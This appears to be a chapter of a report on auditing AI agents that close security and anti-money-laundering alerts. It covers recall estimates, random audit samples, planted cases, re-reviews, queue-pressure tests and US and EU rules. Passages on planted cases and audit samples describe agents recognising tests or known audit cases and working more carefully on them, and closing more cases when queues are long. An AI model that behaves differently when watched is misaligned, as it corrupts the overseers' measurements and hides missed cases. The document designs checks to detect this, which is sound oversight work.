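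The AACT paper doesn't make clear what its 1.36% false-negative rate is a share of. In its comparison of AACT with DeepCase on public data, the false-negative rate is one minus recall, so it is a share of all true alerts. But a sample of would-be closures most directly gives the share of closures that are wrong. The paper's summary gives the rate "over millions of alerts", which could even mean a share of everything processed.

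The system's training data show how much this matters. They cover six months and 1,202,868 alerts, of which AACT had closed 728,834 and analysts had investigated 161,886. Applying the 1.36% to each of these three counts gives quite different results.

| If 1.36% is a share of | Missed alerts | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All true alerts | about 2,200 | 98.6% |
| Closed alerts | about 9,900 | 94% |
| All alerts | about 16,400 | 91% |

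Turcotte and colleagues add that the rate amounts to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. They don't state the number of customers, and all three readings would fit this figure if there were more than about 1,600. The first reading matches their definition, and the second matches their method of measurement. Anyone comparing AACT with another system should ask Sophos which reading is correct before treating 98.6% as AACT's recall.

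Weighting is another source of uncertainty. Equal representation means that AACT checks a far larger share of closures in rare categories than in common ones. This is a sensible way to look for mistakes, but estimating the overall error rate then requires weighting each category's results by its size. Suppose AACT closes 99,000 alerts of a common kind and 1,000 of a rare kind, and analysts check 100 of each. They find no true alerts in the common group and 10 in the rare one. The estimated error rate is 5% without weights but 0.1% with them. Turcotte and colleagues don't mention weighting, and without it the published rate could be too high or too low.

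The analysts' labels also limit this audit, as they limited REFINE. An alert counts as true only if an analyst puts it into an investigation. The audit sends the sampled alerts back to the same team, which may dismiss the same attacks again. The analysts' screen also shows AACT's threat score. If the score appears for the sampled alerts, a low one could make analysts less likely to spot a missed attack, as a false "not malicious" verdict did in Bono's trial.

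For all but two of the security events behind the missed alerts, AACT had correctly escalated other alerts from the same event, so analysts could still catch it. The other two were attacks that people reported afterward, and both misses traced back to alerts that analysts had mislabeled. The share of attacks missed completely is therefore lower than the share of alerts missed, but the sample can't reveal attacks that neither the analysts nor the customer ever recognized.

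Before training a new version of AACT, the developers remove every alert that the system closed, so that the new version doesn't learn from those closures. This left 474,034 of the 1,202,868 alerts, with few examples of the kind AACT usually closes. The audit sample supplies some, each with an analyst's verdict. The same sample can therefore measure the current version and help train the next one, as long as the next version is tested on a fresh sample.

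### Estimates that need fewer human checks

An organization doesn't need to know recall if it only wants to know which of two agents misses fewer true cases. It can assign cases to the agents at random and count the true cases each one finds, without reviewing any closed cases. D'Amour, drawing on a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues, explains that a random split gives both agents about the same number of true cases, so the one that finds more must be missing fewer.

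Suppose the invented organization splits its queue evenly between two agents for 30 days and gives each half the same review capacity. Each agent receives about 1,500 true cases. An agent with 80% recall finds about 1,200 of them, and one with 70% recall finds about 1,050. The gap of 150 is about three times what chance would typically produce, so a month is enough to detect it. The audit sample couldn't distinguish two such agents in that time. All alerts from one attack should go to the same agent, because otherwise a find by one agent could lead reviewers to cases that the other had closed. The comparison can't detect attacks that both agents miss.

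Another approach lets a second model judge every closed case and uses human checks to correct its count:

estimated missed cases = number the model calls true + pool size × average of (human verdict − model verdict) in a random sample

Each verdict is 1 for true and 0 for harmless. If the model raises too many false alarms, the average is negative and lowers the count. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a related method for decisions such as hiring and lending. It combines observed outcomes with a model's predictions and accounts for the bias in those predictions.

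The correction is precise only if the model and the human rarely disagree, which is hard to achieve when true cases are this rare. Suppose 600 of the 286,500 cases are true ones that were missed, and the second model reads all the cases and calls 900 true. If it is right about 450 of those, it has wrongly called 450 cases true and overlooked 150 true ones, making 600 mistakes in total. Its accuracy is 99.8%, but disagreements are as rare in the sample as true cases, so the estimate is about as uncertain as the one from human checks alone. The model has to make well under 600 mistakes before it saves any human work.

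A second model built on the same underlying model as the agent may share the agent's blind spots and label the same attacks harmless. Only the human sample can reveal that, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's minimum number of checks still applies to any method that has to be valid whatever the closed cases contain. The second model's judgments are probably more useful for dividing the closed cases into strata. If it flags 900 closed cases and half of them are true, reviewers can read all 900 and recover 450 true cases, then spend the rest of the month's 1,500 checks on a random sample of the cases it labeled harmless. If those 600 checks found no true cases, the remaining pool could still hold about 1,430.

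## How auditors check suppressed cases

A random sample of 1,500 closures a month gives the hypothetical organization a rough estimate of how many true cases it misses. The sample doesn't explain why the agent missed them, and it covers only cases on the list the auditor samples from. Auditors should therefore check that list first, then the records behind the closures, after which they can search for particular kinds of mistakes.

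### Counting every case

Over any period, the cases should balance:

open at the start + raised = sent to a person + closed + merged + expired + open at the end

The number of cases raised has to come from the detectors' own logs. If the auditor takes it from the case-management software, a case lost before it reached the software will be missing from both sides of the comparison, and the totals will still match.

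Suppose the auditor does this for the agent's first 30 days, with no cases open at the start.

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Raised, according to the detectors' logs | 300,000 |
| Sent to a person, including the audit sample | 15,000 |
| Closed as harmless | 256,500 |
| Merged or expired | 0 |
| Open at the end | 27,300 |
| Unaccounted for | 1,200 |

The auditor should match individual case numbers and look for what the missing cases have in common, even though they are only 0.4% of the total. Ignoring them would be reasonable if the software lost cases at random, but if it drops every alert with a large attachment, nobody ever investigates that kind of alert, and an attacker may find out. Matching case numbers also exposes errors that cancel out, such as 1,200 cases lost and another 1,200 counted twice.

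### Rules that stop cases being raised

The counts can balance even when a detector holds cases back. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) against U.S. Bank describes a monitoring tool that added up risk scores for each account or customer every month and raised alerts on the highest totals, up to a fixed number. An account with a high score raised no alert if enough others scored higher. The software's vendor had recommended this setup, though the bank could have chosen to raise an alert for every score above a set threshold.

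Auditors can find such limits in the configuration history, which should show who changed each detection rule, when and why. They should look for disabled rules, raised thresholds, exceptions for particular users, and waiting periods like the bank's 90-day rule. Auditors can also detect a cap from the alert counts. Real activity fluctuates, so a rule that raises exactly 500 alerts every month is almost certainly capped.

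To measure what the limits hide, the auditor can rerun the detectors on archived data without the limits and have people review a sample of the extra cases. A rerun can't find cases that no rule describes, such as the listed people in Huyut's test whose names never triggered an alert, but outside information can help with those. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the US bank examiners' manual, lists employees, law enforcement inquiries and other referrals as sources of unusual activity alongside monitoring software. If a referral turns out to be a true case that no detector raised, the auditor has found a gap. For this to work, someone has to investigate the referrals. U.S. Bank's employees had reported money transfers by people who weren't customers, but according to FinCEN, the anti-money-laundering department did not investigate those referrals until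 June 2013.

### Closure records and the audit sample

Once the list is complete, the auditor can check the agent's record for each closure. Software can do much of this for all 256,500 closures. It can compare the searches in each record with the logs of the systems the agent searched, and confirm that every required search ran and that the findings permitted closure. People then read a sample to judge whether the harmless explanation accounts for the alert, because the agent can reach a wrong verdict even when its record is complete.

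Neither the agent nor its operators should choose that sample. If the agent knows which cases an auditor will read, it can investigate those more carefully. Operators can distort the sample without meaning to, for example by replacing a case because its file won't open. It is safer if the agent finalizes its verdicts and the software locks the list before the auditor generates the random numbers for the draw. If a file is missing, the auditor counts that as a finding and doesn't draw a replacement.

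The auditor's independence also matters. According to FinCEN, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, objected in 2010 that U.S. Bank's validation of its monitoring software was not independent. In 2013, the software's manager was still writing the validation reports. The decision to end a test should also be independent, since U.S. Bank stopped its below-threshold tests when the results were bad.

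### Looking just below the cutoff

A below-threshold test measures what reviewers would find if they read a little further down the ranking. In the invented organization, reviewers read the top 450 cases each day, and the next 500 contain about 12 true cases. A sample of 300 cases drawn from that band over a month should contain about seven true cases.

The auditor can use this to estimate the cost of review. Reading all 500 cases would take about 83 hours, or seven hours for each true case. At $60 an hour, finding each one would cost about $420. If a missed case typically costs much more than that, and a review would usually prevent the loss, hiring more reviewers would pay for itself.

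Managers should agree before the check what they will do about an unwelcome result, because it is easy to explain one away afterward. They might decide that if more than one in 50 of the suppressed cases checked is true, they will either lower the cutoff or have a named person sign for keeping it. In 2009, U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned that a regulator could argue that such tests should lead the bank to work more alerts.

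The test misses true cases that rank much lower, about eight a day in the example, and cases that never received a score. It can also falsely reassure the auditor if the agent closes cases based on evidence rather than score alone. In that situation, the auditor should also test the closures with the weakest evidence, whatever their rank.

### Planting cases with known answers

Some dangerous kinds of cases are so rare that random samples may include none for years. An auditor can instead plant known examples in the live queue. If the agent escalates 45 of 50 planted account takeovers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the agent escalates at least about 80% of takeovers like those.

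That result covers only the kinds of attack the auditor thought of. Inserting a case directly into the queue doesn't test the detectors, so the auditor should sometimes simulate the underlying activity and see whether it triggers an alert. Somebody outside the review team has to keep a list of the planted cases. Otherwise a reviewer might freeze a real customer's account or report an invented person to the authorities.

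Planted cases must look real in case the agent can recognize a test, which GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing than its predecessor in OpenAI's November 2026 evaluations. Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily make a model more careful, but if it does, planted cases will overstate recall:

measured recall = share recognized × recall on those + share not recognized × recall on the rest

Suppose the agent recognizes half of the planted cases and catches all of those, but catches only 70% of the others. The auditor will measure a catch rate of 85%, although the agent catches only 70% of real cases.

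Planted cases are often recognizable from the surrounding records. An invented employee may have no earlier logins or colleagues, and a triage agent searches for that kind of background. Auditors are safer starting from a real attack in the archive, moving it to a current date and a plausible account, and adding matching entries to every log the agent can search.

The auditor can test how well the planted cases are disguised by showing a person or another model 100 cases, each planted or real according to a coin toss, and asking which are which. Guessing would get 59 or more right less than 5% of the time, so a score that high means the planted cases need more work. The auditor can also compare how many searches the agent makes on planted cases and on similar real ones. If it consistently searches more on the planted ones, the auditor shouldn't rely on its recall on them.

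### Re-reviews, later losses and look-backs

In a blind re-review, a person decides a closed case again without seeing the agent's verdict, which avoids automation bias. If the reviewer received only closed cases, they could infer the verdict, so the auditor should mix in some escalated ones. The reviewer also needs access to the original logs. When AIDA searched for a path that the intruder had tried only once, it found nothing further, and its Adversary and Judge agreed to close the case because they had the same limited evidence. A person who read only that case file might well have closed it too.

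A re-review can find poor judgment and searches that were too narrow. It is less likely to find attacks that the organization's analysts habitually mistake for normal activity, because the second reviewer probably makes the same mistake. If the two verdicts differ, someone else should settle the case, since the second reviewer may be wrong.

Later complaints and losses can reveal mistakes that every reviewer would make. The auditor takes each fraud report, refund or police inquiry and checks whether the agent had recently closed a case on the same account. Some matches will be coincidences. If 200 of 10,000 customers with closed alerts later report fraud, compared with 150 of 10,000 similar customers without alerts, only about 50 of the 200 reports suggest missed cases. The auditor still has to open the files to find out which.

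This check works best for harms that victims notice quickly. Cardholders can see stolen card payments on their statements, but a money launderer won't report his own transfer, and a company may never notice that an intruder copied its files. Recent closures also look safer than they are because complaints take time to arrive. The auditor should compare months only after allowing the same amount of time for complaints about each one.

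If a check exposes a serious failure, people do a look-back to determine how far it reached. They reopen every past case that the same cause could have affected. If a log server was offline for an hour, they reopen every case whose closure depended on it during that hour. If one model version misread a kind of transaction, they reopen every similar case that version closed. Good closure records make these cases easy to find, and without them the organization may have to reexamine months of cases.

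U.S. Bank's look-back covered only part of the period in question, but FinCEN reports that it led to more than 2,000 late suspicious activity reports on transactions worth over $700 million. Most of those reports came from suppressed alerts. A separate analysis of the bank's high-risk customers, covering about a year, accounted for more than 136. The information was old by the time the bank reported it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a bank normally has 30 days from first detecting suspicious activity to report it, and never more than 60. A look-back also covers only the failure that prompted it, so it can't replace routine sampling.

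### A second model as checker

A second model can read every closed case, which no human team has time to do. It is good at catching careless errors, such as a misread date, but it may miss the same kinds of errors the agent does.

Suppose the agent closed 600 true cases in a month, and the second model catches 80% of all true cases. If its errors were unrelated to the agent's, it would find 480 of the 600. But the cases the agent missed are probably harder than average, and the second model might catch only 30% of them, or 180. An auditor who assumed the usual 80% would divide 180 by 0.8 and estimate 225 missed cases instead of 600.

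Using a different developer's model may reduce this overlap but won't necessarily remove it, because two models can learn from similar data and misread the same attacker's text. On ALERT-BENCH, five agent designs built on one model all missed the same 26 attack alerts. The auditor can measure the overlap by giving the second model true cases that the agent wrongly closed and counting how many it also labels harmless. Those cases must come from a sample that people reviewed or from later losses, because the second model will appear to miss none if it is tested on cases it found itself.

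The second model should judge each case before seeing the agent's verdict, and it should be able to run its own searches. If it judges a case to be a real problem, a person should review the case. Cases it judges harmless should have the same chance as before of entering the random sample.

### Testing for workload pressure

A shortage of reviewers may change how far down the ranking people read, but it shouldn't change which cases the agent calls harmless. An auditor can test this by giving the agent the same archived cases twice, once with a short queue and once with a long one.

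In a hypothetical audit, the auditor selects 400 cases, many of them close calls. The agent investigates each case twice from a fresh start, with the same records, tools and instructions. Its screen shows 40 waiting cases and a full team of reviewers in one run, and 30,000 waiting cases and two reviewers out sick in the other. The clock in both runs is set to the date of the case, so the agent can't tell from an old timestamp that it is being tested.

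The auditor compares only whether the agent closed each case as harmless. If a case moves from "escalated" to "not reviewed for lack of capacity", the agent has followed the rules.

| | Closed with the long queue | Left open with the long queue |
|---|---|---|
| Closed with the short queue | 290 | 2 |
| Left open with the short queue | 12 | 96 |

Closures rise from 292 to 302. Some changes are normal, because a language model can give different answers to the same case. The exact McNemar test therefore looks only at the 14 cases that changed. If the length of the queue had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, is:

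p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013

The numbers in brackets count the ways none, one or two of the 14 changes could go against the majority. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance in about one test in 77, so the agent probably closes more cases when the queue is long.

To measure harm, which the p-value doesn't do, the auditor has to open the 12 cases and count how many were true. A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove safety. If only six cases changed, five of them toward closure, p would be about 0.22, and the sensible response would be to test more cases. Alerts from a single attack shouldn't count as separate cases, because the agent may change its decision on all of them for the same reason.

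The simplest remedy is to hide the queue's length from the agent and let ordinary software decide how many cases reviewers can take. If a busy system allows the agent fewer searches or less time, the queue can still affect the agent indirectly, and the auditor should repeat the test with those limits on.

### Duties on US banks

US law gives auditors of bank systems some support, though it rarely specifies how to test an AI agent. The main rule requires banks to have an anti-money-laundering program with independent testing, which either bank staff or an outside party may do. The version current in August 2026 is in *Title 31* (2026) of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It doesn't mention samples of closed alerts, planted cases or AI.

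The government's lawsuit against U.S. Bank gives a better idea of what a full test should cover. The U.S. Department of Justice asked the court to make the bank meet with FinCEN every year for two years and identify its independent tests, including validation of the monitoring software and reviews of how the bank generated, investigated and resolved alerts. An audit of closed alerts alone would have missed the caps because they applied when alerts were generated.

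In April 2026, FinCEN proposed new program rules. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that testers would have to be independent of the anti-money-laundering function and use objective criteria to judge whether the bank had set up, carried out and resourced its program in line with its own risk assessment. They should not substitute their subjective judgment for the bank's. A written recall floor and a random sample would fit that approach well, while an auditor who merely felt that the agent closed too many cases might have little basis for objecting. Because testers would assess the program's resources, they could also examine limits based on staffing.

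Other parts of the proposal could reduce the pressure on banks. If a bank had properly established its program, FinCEN generally would not take enforcement action unless the bank had a significant or systemic failure in running it. FinCEN's director would also consider whether the bank used innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrated the program's effectiveness. Measured recall would be much better evidence of effectiveness than a closure rate. The proposal would also apply to other financial businesses, including casinos, money services businesses and, according to the official text, loan or finance companies. In late October 2026, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, still described the agencies' program rules as proposals. The Federal Reserve had published a matching proposal in July.

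In April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also replaced their main guidance on statistical models, which dated from 2011, and withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance excludes generative AI, agentic AI and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. A statistical program that ranks alerts could therefore be covered, but an AI agent that closes alerts or a simple numerical cap would not. Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A footnote quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, leaves controls for the excluded tools to each bank's own risk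 management.

The OCC partly filled that gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a nonbinding framework for its examiners that uses "super intelligence" as the new official term for AI. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, including those for fraud detection. It suggests stronger controls and more independent validation where a failure would do more damage, however simple or sophisticated the technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A missed laundering scheme is one such event, and it would not show up in average accuracy.

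*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

Part 504 of the New York financial regulator's rules is more specific. It requires state-licensed banks, branches of foreign banks, check cashers and money transmitters to test their transaction monitoring end to end, before and after putting it into use, and to document its thresholds and the assumptions behind them. Each year the board or a senior officer must certify compliance. The rule covers monitoring for money laundering and screening for sanctions, so it would not apply to a bank's security alerts.

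### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and to allow effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to override or stop the system, and the Act mentions automation bias. Organizations that use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a review of past cases, because U.S. Bank's caps lasted at least five years.

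Many triage agents fall outside these duties. The Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, but its credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Tools used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so operators should check the current consolidated text.

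The Digital Services Act sets a more direct rule for online platforms. Users can complain to a platform that removes their post or rejects their report of illegal content. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on each complaint, and the platform may not make that decision solely by automated means. This duty does not extend to every initial report, and small companies are mostly exempt. It did not yet apply to Meta when the company automatically closed the appeal about Holocaust denial in May 2023. A large platform that automatically closed a complaint covered by the Act today would probably be breaking the law.

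### Findings that should suspend automatic closure

When an operator suspends automatic closure, the agent can keep investigating cases and making recommendations, but the cases stay open as unreviewed until a person decides them. Reviewers can't read an extra 8,550 cases a day, so the suspension should cover only the affected classes where possible.

A few findings undermine every figure the organization has, and should stop automatic closure everywhere:

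- Cases are missing from the count, and nobody can trace them within a fixed time, such as two working days.
- The agent or its operators chose the audit sample, changed it, or knew in advance which cases it would contain.
- The agent's records list searches that never ran.
- The workload test shows that the agent calls more cases harmless when the queue is long.

For other findings, it is enough to suspend automatic closure in the affected classes. These findings include an unapproved cap or filter that holds back potentially serious cases, and any automatic closure in a class that always requires human review, since even one shows that the control has failed. The same applies if recall falls below the floor and a larger sample confirms it, or if the agent does much better on planted cases than on comparable real ones. A single missed case in the random sample isn't enough to justify suspension,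 because at 80% recall the invented organization should expect about three a month.

Operators should practice suspending automatic closure before they need to do it. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that federal examiners now ask about kill switches in routine examinations, and Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework suggests testing suspension and recovery arrangements for the more consequential uses. Automatic closure should resume only after the operator has fixed the cause, completed any look-back, and passed a new audit on cases that were not used in the repair.
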